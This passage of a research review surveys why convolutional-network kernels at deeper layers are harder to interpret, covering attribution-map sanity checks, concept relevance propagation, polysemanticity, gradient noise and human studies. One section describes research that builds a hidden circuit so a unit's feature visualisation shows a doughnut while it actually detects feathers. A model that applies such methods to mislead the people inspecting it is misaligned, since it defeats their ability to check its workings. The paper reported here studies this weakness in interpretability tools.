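The choice of task also affects the outcome. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) used images containing more than one object and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. The maps highlighted the object each network had learned to use, and both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation passed the sanity check. However, the two networks could differ in every layer, including the lower layers that matter most to guided backpropagation. Two kernels in the same layer of one network are harder to tell apart because they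 share everything below them.

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, offer one explanation for why guided backpropagation, positive-only LRP and related methods produce maps that resemble the photograph. Each method discards terms that would make the backward signal match a layer's responses less well, so the signal moves closer to the responses at each layer and finally closer to the photograph. Under this theory, random weights should not disturb the process as long as they point evenly in every direction. In tests on VGG-16, two kinds of random weights with this property gave maps that matched the photograph about equally well, and a third kind without it did worse.

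Zheng and colleagues dispute parts of the earlier explanations. They show, contrary to Sixt and colleagues, that the maps do change if you delete most of a layer's weights instead of randomising them. This doesn't settle the matter, because deleting so many weights could produce the zero columns or right angles that the rank-1 theorem excludes. They also challenge Binder and colleagues by starting backward passes from either the strongest 10% or the weakest 10% of a layer's non-zero responses. The two maps became almost the same in the higher layers of VGG-16, so the strength of the starting responses can't be what keeps the maps stable. The experiment is also a large-scale version of the kernel swap, although each group mixed many kernels and positions.

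The theories differ on why the maps are stable, but in all of them the maps can depend mainly on the layers below the starting point and how those layers respond to the photograph.

### A test that compares kernels

To find out whether agreement between methods says anything about a particular kernel, you need maps of at least two kernels. Choose kernels A and B from the same layer that respond strongly at the same position in a photograph, and start every backward pass from that position alone. Then calculate the correlation between maps for three comparisons. The values below are invented to show three possible outcomes:

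| Maps compared | Both methods show only the region | Both methods show the feature | Both methods give noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel A, two methods | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Kernel A with one method, kernel B with the other | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Kernels A and B, one method | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 |

In the "region" column, the methods agree just as well when they explain different kernels, so their agreement comes from the photograph or the shared layers. In the "feature" column, agreement drops when the kernel changes. Noise also gives a low correlation between kernels, which alone would look like specificity, but it gives no agreement about kernel A. The first two rows use the same pair of methods, so differences in style, such as one method producing smoother maps, affect both rows.

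The two kernels must respond to different features, because identical maps would be correct if they responded to the same one. Editing the photograph before attribution can establish this. If recolouring the ball stops only kernel A from responding, and removing its stripes stops only kernel B, a feature-specific method should distinguish the two kernels. This check is especially important for optimised inputs, because the suppression loss is designed to make the images for two kernels differ.

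The correlations by Rebuffi and colleagues are a version of the last row for categories instead of kernels, and they suggest that guided backpropagation would belong in the "region" column. For kernels, the evidence is a single pair from Zhuang and colleagues, where each attribution method gave nearly the same picture for both kernels. A proper test would need many pairs of kernels at each depth.

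### Adding the missing "what"

Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) leaves the attribution map to show where a kernel's evidence lies and uses other photographs to show what the kernel detects. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*. It starts LRP from a category score, but at a chosen layer it keeps only the relevance of one kernel:

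```
R(i ← j)  =  z(i,j) / z(j) × R(j)    if unit j belongs to the chosen kernel
          =  0                       otherwise
```

The resulting map shows where the kernel's contribution to this category came from. But LRP continues as usual below that layer, so the detail in the map can have the same lack of specificity.

To find what a kernel responds to, Achtibat and colleagues search a collection of photographs for those in which the kernel was most relevant to a prediction, and use conditional maps to crop or mask them. Researchers more often choose the photographs that activate a kernel most, but strong activation doesn't always affect the network's decision.

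An ordinary attribution map for a photograph of a northern flicker, a type of woodpecker, highlighted mainly the head, without showing whether colour or shape mattered. CRP picked out four kernels. Their reference photographs all showed something red for one kernel, dark eyes for another, and dotted textures for the other two. CRP located the red and the eyes on the bird's head and the dots on its body.

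Four kernels in a late layer of a VGG-16 variant all responded to buttons or keys, and their feature maps partly coincided on a given photograph. The reference photographs showed mostly round buttons for two of them, keyboard keys for another, and a mixture for the last. The round-button kernels also had positive relevance for "remote control" and the keyboard kernel had negative relevance, while the pattern was almost reversed for "laptop". An attribution map of the region alone would not have revealed these differences.

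The reference photographs still need interpretation. Achtibat and colleagues say their names for the features are subjective. They treat each kernel as standing for one concept, but acknowledge that several kernels may encode a concept together. One kernel seemed to detect the lettering of watermarks, but photographs from other categories showed that it also responded to a puma's whiskers and to spiders' webs. "Thin white lines" might describe it better than "lettering". The photographs in a set can also share several features. If every round button is also dark, the set doesn't show whether the kernel responds to shape or colour.

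Achtibat and colleagues tested CRP on people recruited online, with 25 in each group. They trained one network to rely on a black border around the photograph and another not to, and asked participants whether the border had affected a prediction. The table gives the share of correct answers for three of the five methods in the study:

| Explanation | Border had an effect | Border had no effect |
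|---|---|---|
| CRP with reference photographs | 89% | 73% |
| Grad-CAM | 75% | 53% |
| Integrated gradients | 54% | 50% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time. CRP led to the most accurate answers, although participants rated it the least clear. The task favours localisation, however, because a border is easy to recognise from its position alone, and the participants knew which artefact to look for. They didn't have to separate two features in the same place, such as the colour and the stripes of a ball. To do that, a researcher can use CRP's reference photographs to guess which feature the kernel responds to, then edit that feature in the photograph and see whether the kernel stops responding.

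## Why does the image evidence for a deeper kernel become harder to read?

Zhuang and colleagues found deeper kernels harder to interpret, but they didn't measure the difficulty or test what causes it. It may arise partly because these kernels combine earlier features, give the same response to many different images, and may respond to several unrelated things. The explanation method may also contribute, since it can add noise unrelated to the kernel's feature.

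### A deep kernel combines earlier features

A first-layer kernel matches a pattern of colours, while a deeper kernel responds to an arrangement of features that earlier kernels detect. This arrangement may have no colour, edge or texture of its own.

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, traced such arrangements in InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google. One kernel in a mid-to-late layer responds to cars. Its weights favour car windows at the top of the area it covers and wheels at the bottom. In a much simplified version, each part counts as 1 if it is in the right place and 0 otherwise:

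response = max(0, windows above + wheels below − 1)

| What is in the image | Windows above | Wheels below | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Windows alone | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wheels alone | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Wheels above windows | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On a photograph of a car, the gradient is 1 for both the windows and the wheels, so the car kernel's gradient map is exactly the sum of a window kernel's map and a wheel kernel's map. The map shows both parts, but it doesn't show that the kernel responds only when both are present and the windows are above the wheels.

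Composition doesn't always make a feature hard to see. InceptionV1 also has kernels that detect curves with a radius of about 60 pixels. Their positive weights on simpler curve detectors are arranged along a curve, so the result still looks like a curve. Other kernels respond where fine detail meets a smooth area, which often happens at the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. Although these kernels are in the early layers, they initially confused Olah and colleagues.

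Zeiler and Fergus saw features become more complex with depth in their network. The second layer responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours, the third to textures such as mesh, the fourth to things like dog faces and birds' legs, and the fifth to whole objects. But one fifth-layer kernel responded to a simple feature, the grass in the background. The image patches that activated it most seemed to have little in common until the deconvolution pictures showed the grass.

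Arrangement may also matter less than the car example suggests. For each ImageNet category, Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025), in *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*, stacked six small crops into one image, using only photographs that the network had not assigned to that category. For "basketball", the crops came from photographs classified as a balloon, a racket, a wooden spoon, a rugby ball and, for two of them, a volleyball. A ResNet-50 classified the stack as a basketball, and the procedure worked for 71% of the 1,000 categories. A category's score can therefore be high without a coherent object in the image. This is weaker evidence about single kernels, since each crop was 74 pixels wide and could still contain a small arrangement of parts.

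Researchers disagree about how much networks detect objects rather than textures and local patterns. Olah and colleagues believe that most kernels have understandable features, but note that it is hard to tell an object detector from a detector of a texture that usually appears with the object.

### Many images give the same response

A kernel is invariant to a change in the image if the change doesn't affect the kernel's response. ReLU creates invariance by discarding information about negative sums, and max-pooling does so by discarding information about exact positions and smaller responses.

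The textbook edge detector is small enough for us to count the effect. There are 256 possible rows of eight black or white pixels. The table shows how many of them give the same map as the original row, 1 1 0 0 0 0 1 1.

| Stage | Map | Rows that give this map |
|---|---|---|
| Before ReLU | 0 1 0 0 0 −1 0 | 1 |
| After ReLU | 0 1 0 0 0 0 0 | 12 |
| After pooling | 1 0 0 | 32 |

All 32 rows have a white-to-black edge somewhere in the first three pixels, but they differ elsewhere. If you saw only one row, you couldn't tell which part was necessary.

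Networks also learn invariances through their weights. In InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues found separate pathways for dog heads facing left and dog heads facing right. The pathways inhibit each other over three layers, and then a later kernel takes positive input from both, so it responds to a head facing either way. When the researchers optimised an image to activate this kernel, the result was informative but showed a dog head with impossible geometry.

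Counting constraints gives a rough idea of how invariance grows with depth. An input image for VGG-16 has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. If each value in a kernel's feature map is one condition that the image must meet, the numbers are:

| Last layer of block | Conditions from one feature map | Input values per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,176 | 3 |
| 2 | 12,544 | 12 |
| 3 | 3,136 | 48 |
| 4 | 784 | 192 |
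| 5 | 196 | 768 |

The suppression loss that Zhuang and colleagues use adds conditions on the other kernels in the layer. In block 1 there are about 3.2 million of these conditions (64 × 50,176), far more than the number of input values, but in block 5 there are 100,352 (512 × 196), which is still fewer than that number. An optimised input is therefore much less tightly determined for a block 5 kernel than for a block 1 kernel.

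These counts are only a guide. After a ReLU, a zero means only that the sum was not positive, so a map with 12 active positions out of 196 gives 12 equations and 184 much looser inequalities. Neighbouring positions in block 5 share most of their input pixels, so their conditions partly overlap. On the other hand, pixel values have a limited range, and most images that meet the conditions look nothing like photographs.

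The count also can't explain the difficulty on its own. A block 1 map leaves at least two thirds of the input's degrees of freedom unconstrained, yet block 1 kernels are fairly easy to read. The difficulty depends on whether the images that produce the same map share something visible. With a first-layer green detector, those images all have green in the same places. With the dog-head kernel, they share a head that may face either way, which no single picture can show properly.

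The direct evidence that invariance grows with depth is a set of examples. Zeiler and Fergus displayed the nine strongest responses for each kernel in a sample and saw more variation within a kernel at higher layers. Zhuang and colleagues optimised several inputs for one feature map, but didn't compare how much such inputs varied at different depths.

### Kernels that respond to unrelated features

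A polysemantic kernel responds to several unrelated features. One in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues ruled out the possibility that it detects a subtle feature shared by cats and cars, because images optimised for the kernel contained whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. The dog-head kernel, by contrast, responds to two views of the same thing.

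InceptionV1 has a car kernel in one layer but no dedicated car kernel in the next. Instead, it spreads the car feature over several kernels that mainly respond to other things, especially dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and think networks do it to save kernels. A layer with n kernels has only n directions at exact right angles to each other, but far more that are almost at right angles. The network can therefore store more features than it has kernels, as long as the features that share kernels rarely appear in the same image.

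Polysemanticity makes the evidence harder to read when you compare photographs and look for one feature that explains them all. It need not make a single attribution map harder to read. On a photograph of a cat, a map for the cat-and-car kernel could correctly highlight the cat's face. Polysemanticity could also affect optimised inputs. The search only has to reproduce the response, so it might replace the cat's face with something like the front of a car if that activated fewer of the other kernels.

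Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, separate a neuron's features by looking at which neurons in the layer below produced each response:

1. Collect the 100 images that activate the neuron most.
2. For each image, calculate how much every neuron i in the layer below contributed to the response of neuron k: R(i) = A(i) × ∂A(k)/∂A(i), where A is a neuron's activation.
3. Group the images with similar contributions, using k-means, an algorithm that sorts data into a preset number of clusters. Each cluster becomes a "virtual neuron".

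For the cat-and-car kernel, whisker and fur detectors might contribute most on some images and headlight detectors on others. To classify a new image, you calculate the detectors' contributions and find the nearest cluster.

Dreyer and colleagues applied this to the penultimate layer of three ResNet models. They split one neuron into "lipstick" and "boar", and another into white spots on dark round objects and white spots on birds' wings. Other neurons had only one clear feature, such as lines or the structure of coral. They scored the clusters by using CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, to measure how similar the image crops were within and between clusters. Grouping by contributions separated the crops better than grouping by the layer's own activations. The layer's activations reflect everything in the photograph, so for a neuron that responded to vegetation on the horizon,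 they also varied with unrelated boats and aeroplanes.

Dreyer and colleagues use CLIP's similarity scores in place of human judgement and say that tests with people would be valuable. The number of features is partly the researcher's choice, because k-means with two clusters returns two clusters even for a neuron with one feature. They studied only one layer of each network, so the results don't show whether polysemanticity increases with depth.

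Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, identify polysemantic kernels and split each one into several channels that each respond to one concept, so researchers can study individual channels again. *DUNE* (2026) also aims to avoid making the network's predictions worse when separating the features.

### Checkerboard noise

Some of what makes a map hard to read comes from the way the backward pass treats the network's shrinking steps. A strided convolution shrinks a map by moving the kernel two positions at a time instead of one. Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) show the effect with a kernel whose weights are 1 and 1 in the top row and 1 and −1 in the bottom row. They slide it over an image in which every pixel is 1. Each pixel meets only one of the four weights, so the gradient of the summed output repeats the kernel:

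```
 1   1   1   1
 1  -1   1  -1
 1   1   1   1
 1  -1   1  -1
```

The image is uniform, so the pattern can't come from anything in it. If the kernel moved one position at a time, every pixel away from the border would be multiplied by all four weights and have a gradient of 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2. With a 3 × 3 kernel and a stride of 2, pixels are multiplied by one, two or four of the nine weights, which also produces a regular pattern.

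Herdt and colleagues found that this noise dominated attribution maps computed at hidden layers, and tested three remedies:

- **Averaging the backward pass:** they shift the gradient by zero or one position in each direction and average the four versions. In the example, every pixel then gets (1 + 1 + 1 − 1) / 4 = 0.5.
- **Averaging the forward pass:** they run the strided convolution on four shifted inputs and average the outputs, which changes the network's predictions.
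- **Training a replacement:** they replace the strided convolution with two ordinary convolutions and a smooth shrinking step between them, trained to give the same output.

They measured noise by total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring scores. They also used two tests of whether a map finds influential pixels. The insertion test adds the highest-scoring pixels to a blurred photograph, which should raise the category's score quickly. The deletion test removes those pixels, which should lower the score quickly, so a low deletion score is better.

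| Remedy | Reduction in noise, gradient maps | ResNet-34 accuracy (originally 73.29%) | Insertion score, DeepLIFT | Deletion score, DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged backward pass | 19.5% | Unchanged | 0.8% higher | 16% higher |
| Averaged forward pass | 21.8% | 53.25% | 7% lower | 44% higher |
| Trained replacement | 12.6% | 73.12% | 2% higher | 11–12% higher |

All three remedies made the maps smoother but worsened the deletion score. Herdt and colleagues suggest that the stride makes the original network rely on some pixels more than others. Part of the checkerboard may therefore reflect the network's behavior correctly, even though it provides no useful information about the image.

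VGG-16 has no strided convolutions, so this source of noise can't explain what Zhuang and colleagues saw. But max-pooling has a similar effect, because it sends the whole backward signal to one position in each window and nothing to the others. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) measured how much fine, rapidly alternating detail the gradient contained at each layer of a ResNet-50. The amount of this detail jumped at each max-pooling step and rose much less with average pooling, which spreads the signal evenly. VGG-16 gave similar results. The backward signal from a block 5 kernel in VGG-16 crosses four pooling steps on its way to the image, while the signal from a block 1 kernel crosses none, so this noise should get worse with depth.

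An untrained ResNet-50 showed much the same jumps. Its kernels had learned nothing, so the noise must come largely from the architecture.

Muzellec and colleagues remove the finest detail from the gradient with a filter called FORGrad. For each network and attribution method, they choose the cut-off that gives the best difference between insertion and deletion scores on training images. Filtering improved every gradient-based method they tested. The filtered gradient also predicted the effect of small changes to the image almost as well as the unfiltered one, which suggests that the discarded detail carried little information about the output. They tested FORGrad on category scores, so the best cut-off for a kernel might be different.

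Optimised inputs could pick up the same noise, because each step of the search changes the image along the gradient. The regularisation loss that Zhuang and colleagues use doesn't specifically prevent this. It penalises the size of the pixel values, so a checkerboard and a smooth patch receive the same penalty if the total size of their pixel values is the same.

### Shattered gradients

A gradient map describes the kernel's response only for images very close to the photograph. If the gradient changes abruptly from one image to the next, the fine detail in the map is weak evidence of what the kernel detects in general. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017) showed that gradients change this way in deep networks before training.

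Their argument counts paths through the network. A signal can travel along a path only if every ReLU on it is on. With random weights, about half of the ReLUs in each layer are on for a given input, and about a quarter are on for both of two typical inputs. Over L layers, a share of (1/2)^L of the paths is open for one input, and (1/4)^L for both. The gradient adds up the open paths, so the correlation between the gradients for the two inputs is

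(1/4)^L / (1/2)^L = 1 / 2^L

In a plain network, the correlation is 0.25 after 2 layers and about 0.0001 after 13. In residual networks such as ResNet, which add connections that skip layers, it can fall much more slowly, roughly in proportion to 1/√L for L layers. Balduzzi and colleagues saw the same difference in convolutional networks on small photographs. The gradients for different images had a visible group structure in networks with 2 layers. With 50 layers, this structure disappeared in the plain network but remained in the residual one.

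It's unclear how much this affects a trained VGG-16. The formula applies to fully connected networks at the start of training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training. The assumption that a quarter of the ReLUs are on for both inputs also depends on batch normalisation, which the original VGG-16 lacks. Without batch normalisation, that share rises with depth, which should make the gradients more alike than the formula predicts. Balduzzi and colleagues were also studying why deep networks are hard to train rather than how attribution maps look.

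SmoothGrad, which averages the maps from many copies of the photograph with random noise added, should reduce the effect. The averaged map describes a neighbourhood of similar images instead of one exact image, and that broader description is often what a reader wants.

### Which difficulties could a better method remove?

| Cause | Where it comes from | What a better method could do |
|---|---|---|
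| Composition | The kernel | Show the earlier features and how they are arranged |
| Invariance | The kernel | Show several images and what they have in common |
| Polysemanticity | The kernel | Separate the features and explain each one |
| Checkerboard and pooling noise | The network's shrinking steps, made visible by the backward pass | Filter it out or change the backward pass |
| Shattered gradients | The network's gradient | Average over similar images, or use a method without gradients |

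A better method could remove most of the noise without changing the kernel. Occlusion already avoids the noise, although its maps are coarse. Removing noise isn't enough to address the other causes, because a single picture may not be able to show the kernel's whole feature.

For a fuller explanation of the curve detectors, Olah and colleagues combined optimised images, photographs, drawn curves and rotated photographs with an analysis of the weights below and above the kernels. They then set the weights of a replacement by hand, and it behaved much like the original. This method makes deep weights readable by first working out what the kernels below detect, but it takes a great deal of work and becomes harder with polysemantic kernels. If two connected kernels have five meanings each, the one connection between them stands for 25 possible relationships.

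On VGG-16, Zhuang and colleagues found higher kernels harder to interpret even with their own method, which optimises inputs rather than displaying a backward signal as the explanation. Backward-pass noise in the attribution maps is therefore probably not the whole cause, although the search for optimised inputs also follows gradients. A direct test would filter the maps for kernels at every depth and then ask people to identify each kernel's feature. If the deeper kernels' features were still harder to identify, the remaining difficulty would more likely lie in the kernels themselves.

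## Do people find deeper kernels harder to interpret?

Zhuang and colleagues judged by eye that deeper kernels are harder to interpret. That could mean that no familiar concept matches the kernel, that people can't predict which images activate it, or that a single explanation image for it is unreadable. A kernel can be easy to interpret in one sense and hard in another. InceptionV1's dog-head kernel, for example, has an obvious name and a predictable response, but the image optimised to activate it shows an impossible head.

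Most human studies measure naming or prediction, while Zhuang and colleagues were looking at explanation images.

### Matching kernels to named concepts

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, measure how well a kernel's activity coincides with a labelled concept. They combined several image collections with labels for 584 kinds of object, 234 parts, 468 scenes, 47 textures and 32 materials, and gave every pixel one of 11 colour names. Most labels mark exact areas of an image, though those for scenes and textures cover all of it. They then score each kernel in four steps:

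1. Run all the images through the network and record the kernel's feature maps.
2. Find the value that only 0.5% of the kernel's responses exceed.
3. Enlarge each feature map to the size of its image and mark the pixels above that value.
4. For each concept, calculate the intersection over union of the marked pixels and the concept's area, counting all the images together.

A kernel counts as a detector of its best-scoring concept if the score is above 0.04. This is a low bar, because if the marked area and the concept's area are equally large, they need to share only about 8% of their pixels.

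For common colours, however, the threshold can be too high. The marked pixels cover about 0.5% of the collection. If grey covers 20% of it, a kernel whose marked pixels are all grey scores only 0.5 / 20 = 0.025 and fails. The same happens with any colour that covers more than about 12.5% of the pixels. The method may therefore miss some simple colour detectors, which would make low layers look less interpretable than they are.

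Bau and colleagues applied the method to all five convolutional layers of two versions of AlexNet, one trained to recognise scenes and the other objects. Colours and textures dominated the first two layers, while more detectors of objects and parts appeared in the fifth.

People also judged descriptions of kernels in the scene network. Raters saw 15 image patches that strongly activated a kernel and decided whether a phrase described most of them. The first column shows how many kernels had a human-written description that the raters accepted. For those kernels, the other columns show how often a second group of raters accepted the human description and how often raters accepted the automatic label.

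| Layer | Kernels with an accepted description | Second group accepts it | Raters accept the automatic label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 (59%) | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 (49%) | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 (64%) | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 (67%) | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 (76%) | 91% | 71% |

The share of kernels that people could describe rises with depth, apart from a dip at the second layer. The human descriptions don't depend on the 0.04 threshold, so the threshold can't explain this rise.

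The names also seem to be specific to individual kernels. Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 responses of the fifth layer with random mixtures that kept all the information. The mixtures matched 80% fewer distinct concepts than the original kernels.

### Why an object label doesn't make an image readable

These results don't necessarily contradict Zhuang and colleagues, even though a kernel that detects lamps or dogs sounds easier to interpret than one that detects a texture. Network Dissection finds a kernel's label by comparing its feature maps with labelled areas across thousands of images, without using an explanation image, so a kernel can get a clear label even if every attribution map for it is unclear.

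The label can also match the right region but name the wrong feature. The method assigned "crosswalk" to one AlexNet kernel that a human annotator had labelled "horizontal lines", and "chequered" to another that the annotator had labelled "windows". One kernel in GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1) responded to both horses and dogs, and another to both white ellipsoids and jets. A kernel that responds to several unrelated features still gets one label, because the method keeps only the best-scoring one.

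The rise with depth also partly reflects which features have common names. Researchers can often read a first-layer kernel directly from its weights, yet raters accepted the automatic label for only 37% of the describable kernels in that layer. Bau and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of suitable colour and texture labels in their collection. They also suggest that people recognise objects, and agree on them, more easily than shapes and textures.

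Bau and colleagues compared the last convolutional layers of different networks and found the largest number of distinct detectors in ResNet, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. This suggests that deeper networks have more nameable kernels, but because it compares networks rather than layers within one, it doesn't show how kernels change from layer to layer in VGG-16.

### Images that maximise a kernel's response

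Feature visualisation shows what a kernel responds to in general, without starting from a photograph. The usual method, activation maximisation, starts from random noise and changes the pixels to increase the kernel's average response:

```
maximise   (sum of F(X)) / (W × H)  −  penalty(X)
```

Here F(X) is the kernel's feature map for image X, with W × H positions, and the penalty discourages noise and other unnatural patterns. Many versions also shift and rotate the image slightly during the search, so the result doesn't depend on exact pixel positions. Researchers can look for different patterns that activate the same kernel by optimising a set of images together and rewarding differences between them.

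Zhuang and colleagues also optimise images, but they try to match the response to a photograph rather than exceed it. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues found that their synthetic images almost always activated a kernel about ten times as strongly as natural images did. When they stopped optimising at the natural level, the images had much less colour contrast and hardly resembled meaningful features. Zhuang and colleagues also had to increase the contrast of some optimised inputs to make them visible. Feature visualisations may therefore be readable partly because they are exaggerated.

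### Predicting which photograph activates a kernel

Borowski and colleagues tested whether feature visualisations help people predict a kernel's response. Participants saw nine reference images that strongly activated an InceptionV1 kernel and nine that activated it least. These references were either synthetic images or natural photographs. Participants then chose which of two new photographs, always taken from opposite extremes of the kernel's responses, would activate it strongly.

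In the first experiment, ten people familiar with convolutional networks answered questions about 45 kernels. They were right 92% of the time with natural references and 82% with synthetic ones. Without references, their accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. They also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with natural references. In a second experiment with 23 participants, the 13 without relevant expertise did not differ significantly from the experts. With only one strongly activating reference, accuracy fell to 73% for a natural image and about 65% for a synthetic one. A single explanation image therefore gives a reader much less information than a full set gave these participants.

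Accuracy showed no clear trend with depth. Only the lowest and highest of the nine tested layers seemed slightly harder, with both kinds of reference. The first experiment had five kernels per layer and one answer from each participant, which gives 50 answers per layer for each kind of reference. With that many answers, an accuracy of 82% has a standard error of at least 5 percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a modest trend. It also started at the first Inception module, which left out the network's earliest convolutions, whose kernels are the easiest to read from their weights.

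Borowski and colleagues expected synthetic images to be easier to use at lower layers, but they weren't. The difficult kernels tended to have varied references, features without a familiar name, or very small decisive details such as eyes. The easy ones often showed a clear object part or shape.

People can answer correctly in this task without identifying the exact feature. Suppose a kernel responds to dogs' ears, all the references show dogs, and the participant must choose between a dog and a lamp. A participant who thinks the kernel detects fur will still choose correctly. This may raise scores most for deeper kernels, since their references often share a recognisable object.

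### Predicting what happens when part of the photograph is covered

A later experiment removes this shortcut by using the same photograph for both options. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) took a photograph that strongly activates a kernel and made two copies, each with a plain square over a different area. One square reduced the kernel's response as much as possible, and the other left it as high as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the kernel more. If the kernel responds to a dog's ears, for example, they need to notice which square covers the ears.

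The study had 323 crowd workers and two experts, and the main results use 50 workers for each kind of reference. Everyone answered questions about 18 InceptionV1 kernels, two from each of nine layers.

| References | Accuracy of crowd workers |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Synthetic images | 67% |
| Natural, mixed or blurred images | 66–67% |

If people know some of the answers and guess the rest, the share they know is twice their accuracy, minus 1. By this estimate, they knew 20% of the answers without references and 34% with synthetic ones, compared with 64% in the first experiment by Borowski and colleagues. The two experts did only slightly better than the crowd workers. Always choosing the copy that left the photograph's main object most visible would have been right about 63% of the time.

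Zimmermann and colleagues blurred each of the nine natural references except for the area that mattered most to the kernel. Showing people the location of the evidence in this way did not make them measurably more accurate at finding it in a new photograph.

People may have learned something about the feature despite their low accuracy. Each square covered 16% of the photograph, and the two squares could overlap. For some photographs, the two copies also differed little in how strongly they activated the kernel, and people tended to do better when the difference was larger. Accuracy varied widely between kernels, and two kernels per layer are too few to separate the effect of depth from differences between individual kernels.

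### Nine models and harder questions

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) is the largest human study and comes closest to settling whether prediction gets harder with depth. It used the two-photograph task on 767 units from nine models, with more than 1,900 participants and 130,000 responses. Thirty people judged each unit. Most were convolutional models, in which a unit is a kernel's channel, but two were vision transformers. Later layers usually have more kernels, so the researchers picked a layer at random and then a unit within it to keep later layers from dominating the sample.

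For most models, a layer's position did not correlate substantially with how well people predicted its units' responses from natural images. The exceptions were a ResNet and a vision transformer trained with CLIP's method on 400 million images. In both, later layers were clearly easier to interpret than early ones. The same two architectures trained on ImageNet showed much weaker correlations. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that training on very large datasets may make later layers more interpretable at the expense of early ones.

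The study did not include VGG-16 among its nine models, and it again left out the first convolutional layers. Including those layers might have revealed a fall in accuracy after the first layer, but the results do not suggest that prediction becomes steadily harder through the rest of a network.

The 2023 study also differs from Network Dissection on architectures. It found no newer model easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, while Network Dissection found more nameable kernels in ResNet. Evidently, people can't always predict the response of a kernel that has a name, and they may be able to predict the responses of some kernels that don't.

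Zimmermann and colleagues also found no reliable relationship between how easy a kernel was to interpret and how concentrated its activity was in one part of the feature map. They had expected concentrated activity to help, since people could see what was at the peak. Kernels that responded to few images weren't easier to interpret either.

Accuracy with natural references was about 80% for all nine models when the questions used the most and least activating photographs. For two ResNet-50 models, the researchers repeated the test with less extreme photographs, starting at the 99th percentile of a unit's activations. Accuracy fell sharply with natural references and came close to chance with synthetic ones. The participants had learned to recognise extreme cases, which shows much less understanding than knowing how a kernel behaves on ordinary photographs. The researchers didn't report whether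 accuracy fell more at deeper layers.

### Replacing or supplementing the human judges

Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units on people would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) therefore introduces an automated score for individual units that correlates well with existing human results. It also reproduces the human ranking of the nine models, according to the Brendel Group's *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*. The score can cover every kernel in every layer, which would solve the small-sample problem. But its developers checked it against the two-photograph task, so a high score shows that a kernel's extremes are predictable without showing that one explanation image is readable.

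*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) scores several properties separately. One is "clarity", or how easy it is to see a common theme in a set of example images, and another is polysemanticity. The study also compared these scores with people's judgements. Separate scores are useful for studying depth because a deep kernel could have two themes that are each clear.

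Some newer studies ask people to describe features in their own words. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) separately scores whether participants can click where a feature is active and whether they can say what it is. The second score compares their descriptions with each other and with image crops around the feature's strongest activity. The study selects features across the full range of location scores to check whether those that are easy to locate are also easy to describe. It covers vision foundation models (large, general-purpose image models). Applying the same design to kernels at several depths would directly test the distinction between localisation and specificity.

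*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) comes closer to testing the readability of explanation images. In its pilot study, four people and two AI models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-flash-lite, described what sets of four generated images had in common and rated their clarity from 1 to 4, without knowing which method had produced them. Of the three methods compared, all six raters scored the same one highest. This is some evidence that AI models can help compare explanation images, though six raters are very few. The images showed 100 features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a layer's responses as many rarely active features, so the result may not carry over to individual kernels. The study compared visualisation methods rather than layers.

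### A readable image can still mislead

A clear feature visualisation may also have little to do with how a kernel behaves on photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, demonstrated this by building a unit that responds to feathers in photographs but has a doughnut as its feature visualisation. They trained a small classifier, E, to output 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image from the visualisation process. They then connected it to an existing feather unit, F, and doughnut unit, D. With k as a very large number, the circuit works like this:

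```
B  =  max(0, D − k × E)
C  =  max(0, F − k × (1 − E))
A  =  B + C
```

When the input is a photograph, E is 1, so B is 0 and A copies the feather unit. During feature visualisation, E is 0, so C is 0 and A copies the doughnut unit. Geirhos and colleagues used such circuits to change the visualisations of every unit in InceptionV1's last layer, and the network's ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a different technique, they made the visualisations of all 512 units in a ResNet-50 layer nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy.

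Nobody had tampered with the networks in the human experiments, so these tricks don't explain those results. But Geirhos and colleagues also found that ordinary networks process feature visualisations largely along different paths from natural images. This may be one reason natural references helped people more in the two-photograph task. It also means that asking people whether an image is clear can't establish whether it explains the kernel.

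### Which kind of difficulty increases with depth?

| What "harder" means | Main evidence | What happens at deeper layers |
|---|---|---|
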